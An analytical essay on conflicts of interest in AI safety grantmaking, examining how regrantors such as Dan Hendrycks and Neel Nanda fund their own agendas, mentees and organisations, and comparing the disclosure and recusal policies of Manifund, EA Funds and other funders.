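A regrantor who publishes a criticism may save other donors from a bad grant, but she gains little herself and risks offending a colleague. Becker still left critical comments on several proposals and hoped that others found them useful. Even Manifund's staff were careful when they listed three grants as poor fits for regranting. Austin Chen added a note to Richardson's review saying that they weren't calling the grants bad and that some of the recipients deserved far more money. Dan Hendrycks, whose grant was on the list, still disputed his inclusion, arguing that the project had launched only a couple of weeks earlier and that his grant for the WMDP benchmark was a better example. His objection was fair, and Manifund printed it, but most regrantors would find it easier to say nothing about a project they didn't like.

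The comments on a grant page are probably more positive than what people in the field really think, and a donor can't tell whether a regrantor who hasn't commented disliked the project or never read it. Kidd wrote that he knew of very little public analysis of what AI safety organisations achieve and wanted more.

People also invent explanations when funders don't give any. After Open Philanthropy declined to fund AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers to the field, an observer claimed that an organiser's public stances had made a grant politically impossible. The leader of the team responsible then said publicly that the camp leadership's involvement in protests hadn't been a factor.

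### Waiting for someone else to pay

Regrantors can also hold back from a project that they all like, as in Chen's "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research.

Suppose two regrantors, Ana and Ben, agree that a $50,000 project would do 100 units of good. Ana thinks her next-best grant of that size would do 60 units and Ben's only 30, while Ben thinks the reverse. If Ben pays for the project, Ana expects 160 units in total, because she can still make her own favourite grant. She expects 130 if she pays and 90 if neither does. She would therefore rather pay than let the project go unfunded, but she would prefer Ben to pay. If each month of delay reduces the project's value by 10 units, she could wait almost three months and still come out ahead, provided that Ben gives in. Ben can make the same calculation, so both may wait.

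If Ana and Ben thought equally well of each other's next-best grants, it wouldn't matter to either of them who paid. Each waits in order to save money for ideas that the other values less. Splitting the cost would give each of them 145 units by their own estimate, which is more than they would get by paying alone. Stein-Perlman thinks matching one another's donations can be a good way to do this, but he has no general rule for how funders should share costs and calls the problem "messy". He thinks it is uncooperative for funders to have a policy of holding back so that they pay only for what nobody else will fund.

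Becker responded by occasionally making a small grant, which showed others that somebody was seriously interested without fully endorsing the project. He also held back from some projects he found exciting because other grantmakers could assess them more easily, and all of those projects got funded. Waiting is sensible when a better-informed person really is about to decide.

Chen would prefer regrantors to behave like angel investors, who compete to get into a good company early. But competing to fund projects early can also go wrong. Several donors told a Long-Term Future Fund manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would support them and they could provide the money faster. The manager found that the fund had already rejected some of these projects, Zhang reported. The donors could have learned this by sending the fund a short message.

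### Do program officers have it easier?

Full-time program officers have friends in the field as well. One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy argued that conflicts were less common at Open Philanthropy because most of its grants went to people outside the effective altruism community. Habryka replied that people who investigate grants make friends in whatever field they fund. He had the impression that some Open Philanthropy staff had helped with projects that grew into the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and had not recused themselves from decisions about funding it.

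Program officers also have more power than regrantors. Coefficient Giving spent about 200 times as much on AI safety in 2025 as Manifund's regrantors gave in their 2025 cycle, so an applicant has far more reason to flatter its staff and hide bad news from them. An applicant who offends one regrantor can try another, but if he offends the program officer who handles his subject at the largest foundation, he may have nowhere else to get a grant of the same size.

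Rivalry should trouble program officers less than researchers who make grants, because program officers aren't racing applicants to publish a result and don't need applicants to review their papers. They can also blame a refusal on the foundation's priorities, while a regrantor who decides alone has to admit that she preferred something else. But program officers change jobs too, and Habryka thought that some of the Open Philanthropy staff who had helped the think tank get started later went to work there.

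## The pull toward one's own agenda, mentees and organisation

A program officer may once have helped to start a group she now funds, but a working researcher forms ties like that every year. She has a research agenda to advance, students who need salaries, co-authors who need computing time and, in some cases, an organisation with a budget to fill. A donor who defers to her judgment is partly paying for her leanings, so it is too hasty to call all of this bias.

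### Four kinds of partiality

The mildest form of this pull is toward funding work the researcher already believes in. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability presumably thinks it matters, and her grants will reflect that. The donor benefits from an opinion formed by doing the work, and the money sometimes reaches ideas that have gone out of fashion. When Ryan Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, he admitted in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that a group with its budget and record didn't depend much on his grant. He thought the grant was still meaningful because large funders had been moving away from interpretability and from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

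The donor risks relying on a researcher who is wrong about her own field and will be among the last to notice. Choosing another expert may only replace one conviction with its opposite. AI Frontiers' author page, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists an article called "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", and mechanistic interpretability is Neel Nanda's field. Both men know far more about neural networks than almost any donor does, so the donor can't determine whether interpretability deserves the money by deferring to expertise.

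Danielle Li's model of a biased adviser shows another difference between belief and the other kinds of pull. A researcher who merely believes in her agenda may get no private benefit, *B*, when a project wins. She just overestimates the project's quality, *Q*. Conflict-of-interest rules won't catch that, because she has nothing to declare.

A grantmaker benefits from funding her own mentee. His paper usually carries her name, and she doesn't want the months she spent on him to be wasted. The donor benefits too, because she knows things about him that no application form conveys. But she has never watched the student down the corridor work, so she can't compare the two. If both look equally good on paper, even an honest grantmaker will probably fund the mentee she is sure about every time, although the other student is better in half the cases.

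A researcher who makes a grant to a collaborator can be paying for labour on her own next paper, and a collaborator of equal standing is better placed than a student to return the favour. Working with a group also lets the donor see how it behaves when nobody is assessing it. In the 2025 cycle, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen gave Lightcone Infrastructure a combined $60,000. Mangla noted that her employer, the AI Futures Project, had been working with Lightcone on new projects, and Larsen, who also works there, added his own conflict-of-interest note, according to Manifund.

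The donor gains least when the researcher funds her own organisation. She knows it better than anyone, but any director asking for donations knows their own organisation equally well. The grant may pay her or her colleagues, and no outsider has compared the project with alternatives.

### Two grants by Dan Hendrycks

Around the start of 2025 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his Manifund budget to a proposed website for articles about AI safety. The public application on Manifund, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, described a site between social media and academic journals, modelled on the legal site Lawfare. The money would pay for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing. The team consisted of Hendrycks and two of the centre's staff, its managing director and its communications director, who had spent over a decade at the BBC.

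Hendrycks's note on the grant is a few lines long. He thought the field needed such a site and the team had the right experience and contacts, but he worried about keeping up the supply of good articles. To decide on the amount, he "reviewed a budget". Under conflicts of interest, he wrote that he would be advising the project.

That was true but left a lot out. He ran the organisation behind the site, and when the site opened as AI Frontiers he became its editor-in-chief. The centre funds it. The team list showed the connection, so he wasn't hiding it, but someone who read only the conflict statement would have pictured an outside expert who offered occasional advice.

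Richardson thought a donor might defer to Hendrycks either for his work at the centre or for his ability to find and judge other people's work. Donors who value his work at the centre can give to it directly. Regranting exists for donors who value his ability to find and judge other work, and this grant made no use of it. Richardson still called the grant a reasonable use of money and didn't want to stop regrantors from funding projects they were involved in, but he wanted some extra scepticism when they did.

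His argument holds however good AI Frontiers turns out to be, so Hendrycks's reply only partly answers it. Hendrycks had pointed to his $190,000 grant of January 2024 for the WMDP benchmark, which had had time to show its value. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers wanted $280,000, but according to Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, the regrantors had only $190,000 left.

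By the usual standards of research, the benchmark did very well. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put the cost of its 4,157 questions at over $200,000, so the grant could have covered most of the bill. They also developed a method to make a model forget the dangerous material. The method cut one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5 per cent to 29.3 (guessing would give 25), while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57. It also removed a lot of harmless knowledge of introductory virology, and it didn't stop people teaching the dangerous material back to an open model. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in research on forgetting, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it to test a new method.

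But Hendrycks was much closer to this project than an adviser usually is. He was one of the paper's two senior authors. The Center for AI Safety said in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it had convened the consortium behind the questions with the company Scale AI. The two research leads, a doctoral student and an undergraduate, had already written a paper with Hendrycks in 2023, and the undergraduate, Nathaniel Li, thanks Hendrycks on his website for supervising him. Hendrycks also seems to have written part of the application, which introduces both students in the third person and then continues, "I will also help advise this project". In his conflict statement on the grant, he again said that he would be helping to advise.

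So a single grant supported work Hendrycks believed in, a mentee, his collaborators and his own organisation. The project succeeded, and these ties may have helped, because he knew what the students could do and could help them do it. The paper came out two months after the grant, so the work was probably well under way when the grant was made. A donor who rightly thought Hendrycks was an excellent researcher could have supported the same project by giving to the centre, so Richardson's argument applies to WMDP as well as to AI Frontiers.

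Regranting added the appearance of an independent choice. When Manifund listed WMDP among its best grants in 2026, it described the recipients as a PhD student and an undergraduate and named Hendrycks only as the regrantor. A prospective donor would think he had spotted young talent. The paper's acknowledgments don't mention Manifund, so readers wouldn't learn that Hendrycks, one of its senior authors, had also directed money to the project.

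### Where Neel Nanda's money went

Hendrycks's two grants show that the pull can be strong, but they are little evidence of how strong it usually is. It helps to look at everything one working researcher funded. Nanda gave more than any other regrantor in Manifund's 2025 cycle, and Manifund publishes the exact amounts. From April 2025 to June 2026 he made 23 grants worth $449,323, including a $1,500 workshop grant that the programme's index omits.

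The table counts a grant as close to home if the project studies the insides of models, provides tools or events for people who do, or was the work of someone Nanda was mentoring. Projects that might qualify have their own row.

| Type of project | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or work by his mentees | 6 | $49,900 | 11% |
| Possibly close to home | 4 | $17,719 | 4% |
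| Forethought | 1 | $200,000 | 45% |
| Other research and evaluation | 5 | $53,203 | 12% |
| Writing, forecasting, outreach and advice to donors | 7 | $128,501 | 29% |

The six clear cases include $13,000 for TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda originally wrote, and $6,800 towards SAELens, whose author, Joseph Bloom, was once his mentee, according to MATS. Two interpretability workshops received $1,500 each. The other two grants paid for his mentees' work. The uncertain row lists a hallucination detector, a paper on planning in language models, a small project called Seer and the research group Transluce. Even if all four belong in the first row, that row's total is 15 per cent.

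Judging by these figures, Nanda did not use his budget mainly to promote his own field. His largest grant went to an organisation whose subject is far from his own, and he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship that he thought other funders had overlooked.

The result depends heavily on one grant, though. If he had given the $200,000 to an interpretability group instead of Forethought, the share close to his own work would have been 56 per cent. The choice of dates matters just as much. Before April 2025 he had given about $117,000, excluding a few $50 and $100 donations. Around $81,000 of that, or seven-tenths, went to four interpretability projects, three of them on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. After the cycle ended he made two more grants, worth $20,400, both for interpretability. Over all three periods the share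 is about a quarter.

One explanation for the drop is that he changed his mind about which research is useful. Nanda told would-be mentees in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that his interests had changed a fair bit and that he now held existing interpretability work to a higher standard. If so, counting interpretability grants measures his loyalty to an agenda he had partly left behind. A fairer measure would follow his interests from year to year, but an outsider would have to guess them and could end up counting anything he funded as part of his agenda.

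Judging by project titles in Manifund's index, the other regrantors together put about $13,000 of their roughly $1.55 million into interpretability, which is less than 1 per cent. Nanda, whose field it is, put in $22,800, or 5 per cent of his total, not counting his mentees' papers. His share was about six times theirs. That could be favouritism, or it could be why a donor would want an interpretability researcher in the programme, since nobody else was much interested in maintaining the field's software.

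Joel Becker's grants leaned further toward his own work. He worked at METR for most of the cycle. He gave $72,000 to AI Digest, explaining that his own work had made him excited about testing AI outside the usual benchmarks. He gave another $41,000 to a project on evaluating models' offensive cyber skills. Together, the two grants made up about a third of his $350,000. Three or four researchers are too few to tell which of them is typical.

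### Nanda's defence of funding his mentees

Nanda's two mentee grants are small, but he explained them more frankly than most grantmakers do. One paid two of his MATS scholars $19,200 for two months' work each, at the programme's usual rate, while MATS wasn't funding them. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from another model's apparently unrelated output. In Manifund's *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning* he acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since he had supervised the paper. He wasn't too worried, because he made no money from it and is pickier about whom he mentors than about whom he funds.

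He gave the same reason for a $7,900 grant to Aria Wong, another mentee, who had studied how to stop a model from exploiting loopholes in its training. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* lists her bills for rented processors and AI services.

This argument has some merit. About 32 people reached the online stage of one round of Nanda's mentoring programme, and only about eight would go on to the research stage. Someone who has passed that selection has faced a harder test than most applicants for an $8,000 grant do.

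But this test comes too early, because Nanda chooses mentees for their general promise before the project exists, and the grant is supposed to depend on the project. A very good student can spend three months on an idea that doesn't work, and the supervisor who suggested it isn't the best person to say so. Because money is limited, the mentee's project also has to be better than whatever else the $8,000 would have paid for, not just meet a minimum standard. Nanda's argument doesn't address that comparison.

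Nanda also gains authorship credit. He wrote up the loophole research with Wong and Engels, and he co-wrote a paper on subliminal learning with Blank, Bhatia and colleagues that appears to be the one he funded. A senior researcher with many papers may not care much about one more, but a junior regrantor might care a great deal.

Wong's costs dated from November and December 2025, and the grant came the following March. It could not have caused research that had already happened, but it reimbursed her and may make the next student less nervous about spending. The work seems useful. One outside researcher commented that he uses her code and that her results replicate.

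None of this establishes whether Nanda favours his mentees. That would require knowing which projects he turned down and whether he treated equally good applicants he didn't know the same way, but a list of grants shows only what he funded. Some of the grants also lack public detail. Nanda gave $50,000, as much as all six clear cases together, to Tyler John, formerly of Longview, for independent work as an adviser to philanthropists. Manifund's *Philanthropic advising* records that the platform discussed the background with Nanda and agreed to keep some details private. Manifund has generally told people with grants unsuited to publication to use another funder. The privacy may have been sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking a ninth of his budget for any pull toward his own agenda, mentees or organisation.

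### Money that stays in the same circles

The Long-Term Future Fund published less about its grants than Manifund does. Rebecca Kagan, one of its former managers, left because her seat on the board of Effective Ventures, then the fund's parent charity, took up her time after FTX collapsed. She wrote in 2023 that she hadn't come back because she had grown sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

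Kagan thought that fund managers had very little time, training or support but a fair amount of power, and that the fund had recruited them from too narrow a pool. She wanted a full-time chair, and managers with more time and less expertise, though she added that she hadn't done the hiring and could be wrong. Her complaint isn't about research agendas, since managers without one could still give mostly to people they meet at parties.

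Kagan had a good case on supervision. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, acknowledged at the time that a single manager looked at most applications and that she gave a second opinion herself. Bergal had also dropped the requirement that every grant be public. The claim about social circles is harder to assess. Anyone could apply, and far more people did than the managers could have known. But the fund approved fewer than a third of the applications, and its public database doesn't show which successful applicants the managers knew. Kagan's claim is an impression, but it carries more weight than an outsider's because she saw the process from the inside.

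The group of grantmakers and grantees can also narrow without any single grantmaker noticing. Three of the five regrantors who funded Forethought have had roles in MATS: Kidd heads it, and Nanda and Ethan Perez have supervised its participants. Larsen, another of the 2025 regrantors, trained there. Manifund says that many of its 2025 regrantors, including Marius Hobbhahn, started out as its grantees. Recruiting from past grantees is a natural way to find capable people, but it also means that grant decisions in one year influence who makes them the next.

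Shared training makes agreement less informative. Suppose that *n* experts each misjudge a project by a random amount, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average opinion is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. If five regrantors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7 independent opinions. Adding more people like them doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed 1 / *ρ*, which is two. At a correlation of 0.1 the original five would be worth 3.6. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but people who learned the subject from one another and read the same forum could plausibly reach it.

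The problem gets worse in small specialities. Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on acausal interactions, which concern how agents might cooperate without being able to communicate or affect one another. He had asked several people he trusted in that area, and all of them gave the team good references. They were probably right about the team, but people who work on acausal interactions already think the subject is worth studying, so their praise doesn't help a donor who doubts that. Mangla and Kidd added another $40,000, and no one else gave to the project on Manifund.

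This worry can be overdone. In the same cycle, regrantors paid for a feature film, a musical and a TikTok channel, an unlikely mix for people who all think alike. Hendrycks and Nanda clearly disagree about interpretability. Full-time grantmakers share circles too, and if Kidd was right that the large funders were all retreating from the same two fields, their agreement should be discounted as much as anyone's.

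### Declaring an agenda in advance

Some funders deliberately build a programme around one person's convictions. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for speculative research, put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme led at its launch in 2024 by the researcher David Dalrymple. He had first published a thesis arguing that engineers could control a powerful AI system by having another system check its plans against a mathematical model of the world, and by letting the first system act only with a proof that the risk was acceptably low. ARIA then invited applications to build the parts of this design.

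Dalrymple was more partial than any regrantor discussed so far, in that he wouldn't have funded excellent work on a different approach. But few people would call this a scandal, because ARIA had chosen the thesis knowingly and an interpretability researcher could see that applying would waste her time. Critics could also attack the thesis before most of the money had gone out. And running the programme was Dalrymple's job, while a regrantor makes her choices in a few hours a month.

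Being open about a thesis doesn't make it correct. If nobody can write down a good enough model of the world, many of the programme's grants will disappoint for the same reason. A government can absorb that because it funds many other programmes, but a donor who gives everything to one researcher's agenda has no other grants to fall back on.

When regrantors declare their agendas, donors can use them to decide whom to fund. Manifund has let donors choose regrantors who share their values, and a donor who is unsure about interpretability could split the money between someone like Nanda and someone like Hendrycks. This works only if regrantors fund roughly what they say they will. Hobbhahn had planned to fund work on scheming, but judging by titles, only about $18,000 of his $83,000 went to anything near that subject, perhaps because good applicants were scarce.

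Readers also can't tell from a published thesis whom its author knows. ARIA's applicants could read exactly what Dalrymple believed without learning which of them had worked with him. Donors need to be told about personal ties separately, for each grant, and the wording matters. In a comment on Manifund, Kidd lists his positions at several organisations and explains that he funded only part of a project to limit his conflict of interest. Nanda told readers that he had supervised the paper he was funding. A sceptical donor can use either statement to decide how much weight to give the praise. Hendrycks's statement that he would be advising is worse than it looks, because a donor who reads it will give his praise slightly less weight and think that is enough.

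## Disclosure, recusal and other rules for conflicts of interest

Disclosure informs people about a conflict of interest but doesn't change who makes the decision. Dan Hendrycks, for example, could have fully described his tie to AI Frontiers and still given it $250,000. Recusal takes the decision away from the person with the conflict, which works well when somebody else can judge the project. In alignment, though, the researcher who mentored an applicant or wrote a paper with them may be the only person in a funding programme who understands the proposed work.

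### The 2020 draft

Oliver Habryka drafted a conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund and posted it for comment in February 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism was already drafting rules for all its funds on grants to a manager's own organisation. Under those rules, a manager could not propose such a grant and could take part in the decision only to argue against it. A manager's "own organisation" included any employer from the past 12 months and any group whose board they sat on. A similar rule at Manifund would have stopped Hendrycks's grant to AI Frontiers.

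Habryka's draft covered looser ties. He expected a good share of the fund's grants to go to people the managers already knew, so he reserved recusal for a few cases and relied on disclosure for the rest.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Current romantic partner, or one from the past year | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| Earlier partner (more than three dates, or longer than two weeks) | Publish the tie if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
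| Housemate | Same |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant | Same |
| Close friend (about 4 hours a month together over the past year) | Disclosure, no recusal |
| Collaborator on a project with $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work | Disclosure, no recusal |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

Some mentors would have fallen below the time limits. A mentor who meets a student for an hour a week over three months spends about 13 hours with him, well under both limits. Their joint project would probably have exceeded the $10,000 limit once his stipend and computing costs were included.

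Recusals were to stay private, so a manager who had once dated an applicant could either give up her vote and say nothing in public, or vote and accept that readers would learn of the relationship if the grant went ahead. This condition on voting seems sensible, but several commenters thought it too strict. They worried that people would feel pressured to make their romantic relationships public, or wouldn't apply at all. Habryka replied that romantic relationships were behind more than half of the concrete abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest, and that vaguely worded policies had done nothing about them.

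The draft's handling of rejected applications was a larger gap, though it drew less attention. The fund didn't publish rejections, so Habryka planned no conflict statements for them. A manager who voted against funding a rival or an old enemy would have had to disclose the conflict only to her colleagues. Habryka called this "a bit sad" and said he didn't know what else to do.

### Does recusal throw away the expertise?

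One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's draft thought it fairly obvious that close friendship or active collaboration should require recusal. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a given project, and that these managers were the most likely to have ties to it. The whole team could spend no more than an hour together on each grant. In his experience, a recused manager stopped arguing for a grant, and it then became much less likely to be made.

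Habryka's critics pointed out that a recused manager can still tell her colleagues what she knows. She loses only her vote, and her colleagues have to look harder at the application, which Habryka wanted anyway. The critics were right that she can pass on facts. A colleague who can't follow the mathematics can still use the information that an applicant finishes what he starts, or that somebody has replicated his result. Her sense that an odd idea is promising is harder to pass on, and somebody needs time to listen. By 2023 the fund's managers hardly had time to discuss grants, so Habryka was probably right about the effect recusal would have had at the fund.

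But that was partly because the managers were part-time. One commenter wanted the fund to put more resources into assessing grants until it could adopt a stricter policy. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has since partly met this request by employing a full-time head. A full-time generalist may not understand a proposal any better than Habryka's colleagues did, but she has time to call two other specialists and compare their answers. Donors can still prefer part-time researchers for their contact with the field, but they should count weaker safeguards among the disadvantages.

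Habryka also argued that recusal discourages contact between managers and applicants. If a manager helps start a project and then can't vote on it, she has a reason to keep her distance from promising people, and they have a reason to avoid her. This follows only if recusal causes applications to fail, so it adds little to his first argument. Letting managers vote on their friends' applications creates the opposite incentive, since applicants then do better by befriending managers. Another commenter wanted managers with no connection to the applicants to research these applications themselves, to avoid favouring people "in the community".

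His third argument was that if a manager recused herself, the others would have to take her word that the grant was good, and their votes would reflect their opinion of her. This is the weakest of the three arguments. By his own account, a single person investigated most of the fund's grants while the rest provided basic oversight, so colleagues were already voting largely on trust. Recusal does make that arrangement look more independent than it is. One critic noticed the same thing but drew the opposite conclusion, that a recusal policy achieves nothing if the recused manager still decides in practice.

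Habryka cited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the charity evaluator GiveWell as precedents for avoiding recusal. A commenter objected that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few rich people who could ask it about private details, much as the owners of a private company can. Donors to a pooled fund are more like shareholders in a public company and depend on what the managers publish. That is a good reason for a pooled fund to publish more than a foundation does, and Habryka agreed, but it doesn't settle who should vote.

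### What EA Funds did instead

In January 2022 Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, shared an interim version of its internal policy, which moved towards the critics' position. A fund manager who lived with an applicant, or had a romantic relationship, close friendship or close working relationship with one, would by default stay out of the discussion and the vote. She would also give up access to the evaluation document so that her colleagues could write frankly, but they could still ask her opinion as they would ask an outside referee.

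The interim policy also dropped the public disclosure in Habryka's draft. A manager with a conflict had to tell the fund's chair about it, but did not have to say what kind it was, and nobody had to publish it. The rule was stricter than the draft's, but donors had less information to check whether managers followed it.

The policy made an exception for Habryka's hard case. One of its examples was a technical AI safety applicant who lived with the only fund manager who knew the applicant's area well. EA Funds would first consider passing the application to another good grantmaker. If none was available, the chair and the head of EA Funds would discuss the conflict and might let the grant go ahead, because they preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one.

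Managers seem to have used more discretion than the default suggests. Vollmer's successor said in 2022 that EA Funds often advised managers to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion without voting. Linch Zhang at first recused himself over even small conflicts. He later decided that he would definitely recuse himself for romantic relationships, very likely for shared employment or housing, and probably for close friends. He disclosed weaker ties and normally voted. In 2021 Evan Hubinger stayed out of the vote on Adam Shimi, with whom he was working, although Habryka's draft would have allowed him to disclose the collaboration and vote.

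Managers of a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, must recuse themselves from advocating for a grant if they are closely associated with the possible recipient, according to EA Funds' help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*. This is stricter than losing a vote if it also stops them from arguing for the grant informally. When EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, it promised a public grants database and quarterly reports explaining a selection of grants, but the announcement set out no rules on conflicts of interest.

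### Who decides what counts as a conflict?

Manifund relies more on disclosure, and its regrantors' public notes often end with a statement about conflicts. Neel Nanda, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen wrote such statements in the 2025 cycle. The statements are useful, but each regrantor has to judge which ties matter.

Even a conscientious regrantor can judge similar ties differently. When Kidd gave Timaeus $20,000 in 2023, he noted that Jesse Hoogland had been a scholar in MATS, the programme Kidd helps to lead, but wrote that he didn't believe this was a conflict of interest. He later gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, which planned to help people start AI safety organisations, and listed a founder's time at MATS among his conflicts. He explained that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. The same reasoning applies to Hoogland, since Timaeus became one of the programme's best-known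 successes. Kidd disclosed the tie in both cases, so readers could judge it for themselves.

A third party can apply a more consistent standard. One commenter on the 2020 draft described how the Australian public service handles the problem. An official reports any tie that could look like a conflict, and a senior manager decides what to do about it and records the decision, usually after a short exchange. The official doesn't have to judge her own case, and details of her private life aren't published. Habryka disliked the idea of another board. He thought that layers of boards mostly spread accountability until nobody was accountable, and that board members would have even less time than the managers.

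Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, has adopted a similar approach. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and update it at least once a year. The list includes close friends, former employers and professional mentors or mentees, so a tie like Kidd's to Hoogland would probably belong on it. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the people who approve the grant, requiring an independent reviewer, or having the investigator withdraw. The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, which is Habryka's point about scarce expertise, but the investigator doesn't make that choice herself. A platform with a dozen regrantors may not want a legal team for this, but one staff member could do it.

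*COI policies for grantmakers*, a set of suggestions written in July 2023, points out that ordinary workplace policies deal with matters such as hiring a brother's company. They don't help much here because they weren't designed for someone whose whole social circle knows she can hand out money. The suggestions cover volunteers and regrantors as well as full-time staff, and could extend to people whose opinions a fund regularly seeks. Some rejected applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund found that an adviser's private objection can keep a project from being funded, so a fund should know if an adviser competes with the applicant.

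### Ways to keep the expert involved

A fund can also let a conflicted researcher take part while limiting what she can do alone. Habryka said that when the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, the Long-Term Future Fund sought more references and usually still counted the supporters' votes. References help most when they come from people who don't share the supporters' ties or assumptions, and a small field may have few such people.

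Habryka also considered giving a conflicted manager's vote less weight. Suppose four managers score a project, and the fund pays for any project that averages at least 2. If the conflicted manager gives it 5 and the others give it 1, the average is exactly 2 and the project passes. If her score counts for half, the average falls to about 1.6 and the project fails. But if the others know nothing about the subject and give it 4 because of her enthusiasm, halving her weight only lowers the average from 4.25 to 4.14. Reducing her vote protects the fund from her bias when the other managers have their own opinions, but Habryka worried that they often didn't.

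Sometimes the fund can remove a private interest. When the Long-Term Future Fund decided to spend most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had started, Lightcone waived its 3 per cent platform fee and the 2 per cent fee for evaluators. The two fees would have come to about $139,000 on three-quarters of $3.7 million. Habryka still benefits if his platform succeeds, but he doesn't earn a fee for directing this money to it. A mentor could similarly decline authorship of work she funds, though few students would want her to stop helping.

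Requiring a second signature lets someone without the conflict of interest refuse a grant. The conflicted researcher still finds the project and argues for it, and the second signatory questions her and the applicant before any money is paid. Coefficient Giving's independent reviewer has a similar role. The signatory doesn't need to understand the work as well as she does, because he only has to notice when her case is weak. However, he may be another regrantor who will need her signature later, so a platform should not let the same two people approve each other's grants.

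Partial funding leaves part of the decision to other donors. Kidd partly funded a project by a researcher named Mikolaj to analyse the impact of AI safety organisations. Kidd had a conflict of interest, because he helps run one such organisation and advises others, and because his future as a regrantor probably depends on how his grants turn out. He limited his funding both to mitigate this conflict and to leave room for other donors. He also asked Mikolaj to publish the key results so that readers could spot discrepancies. This request may have protected donors more than the partial funding did, since the main danger was a flattering report.

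Kidd doesn't always do this. He advised the group that ran the Australian weekend course, but he paid the full $14,901 for it, so no independent donor had to agree that it deserved the money. He considered the course cheap, and his local knowledge was part of his reason for funding it, which is Habryka's argument again. The course may well have deserved the money.

### Barring gifts to collaborators

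Larger scientific bodies often exclude close colleagues altogether. EMBO, a European organisation for life scientists, bars people from both reviewing and deciding on a candidate if they supervised the candidate's doctorate or postdoctoral work, or published with the candidate in the past five years. A similar rule would probably have barred Nanda from deciding on either of his grants to mentees.

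In *Collective allocation of science funding* (2013), the computer scientist Johan Bollen and his colleagues proposed an exclusion rule for a system in which every scientist is also a funder. Each scientist would receive the same base sum every year and have to pass on a fixed fraction of everything she receives, including gifts from others. If the base is $100,000 and the fraction is one half, a scientist who also receives $200,000 from her peers keeps $150,000 for her own work and gives away $150,000. People whom many scientists trust would end up with more money and more say over where the rest goes.

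That paper only suggested the exclusion rule, saying that scientists "might be prevented" from giving to advisers, advisees, close collaborators or people at their own institution. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), a later version, is firmer. Under it, donations go to "non-affiliated scientists", software finds co-authors and shared employers in publication databases, and funders penalise groups who pass money round in a circle. Neither paper sets a time limit, so it isn't clear whether a collaboration from ten years ago would still count.

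Donations in this system are also anonymous, unlike Manifund's. A scientist who doesn't know who paid her can't easily return the favour and has nobody in particular to flatter. But outsiders can't inspect an individual donor's choices the way they can inspect Nanda's, so they have to trust the software. Publication records would identify Nanda's co-authors, but not a housemate, a friend, or a mentee whose first paper hasn't come out yet.

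Barring advisers from funding their mentees does much less harm in a system with many donors. Bollen and his colleagues' 2013 simulation included 867,872 scientists, so someone whose adviser can't give to her still has hundreds of thousands of other possible donors. A mentee of Nanda's in Manifund's 2025 cycle had about a dozen, and regrantors other than Nanda gave very little to interpretability. Barring Nanda from funding his mentees would have left most interpretability mentees with little or nothing from the programme.

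### A former mentee and $40,000

An invented case helps to compare the rules. Maya, a regrantor, wants to give $40,000 to Tom, whom she mentored last year, so that he can test his method on larger models. She has watched him work and knows which of his early results are solid. She would also be an author on the resulting paper.

Suppose the money would do 40 units of good elsewhere. Tom's project would do 60 units if it is strong and 35 if it is weak. Maya can tell which it is, but the strong and weak versions look identical on paper. As in Danielle Li's model of a biased adviser, Maya also gets a private benefit if the project is funded, worth 8 units to her. She therefore approves the project even when it is weak, since 35 + 8 is more than 40.

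If the only rule is disclosure, Maya uses everything she knows and the $40,000 grant to Tom always goes ahead. Readers learn that she mentored him, so they can discount her praise, and donors can cut her budget the next year, but by then Tom already has the money.

Unlike a fund manager, a regrantor who fully recuses herself has no colleagues to take over the vote. If Maya recuses herself from Tom's application, the money goes to another project and Tom has to find a funder who doesn't know him. She can't favour him or be suspected of it, but what she learned in three months of meetings is lost. She could write him a reference, as recused managers could at EA Funds, and another funder might then support him.

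A second signatory hears Maya's case and questions Tom. Suppose the signatory approves four in five strong projects and three in ten weak ones. The decision still uses most of what Maya knows, and the signatory stops most of the weak grants but also turns down some good ones.

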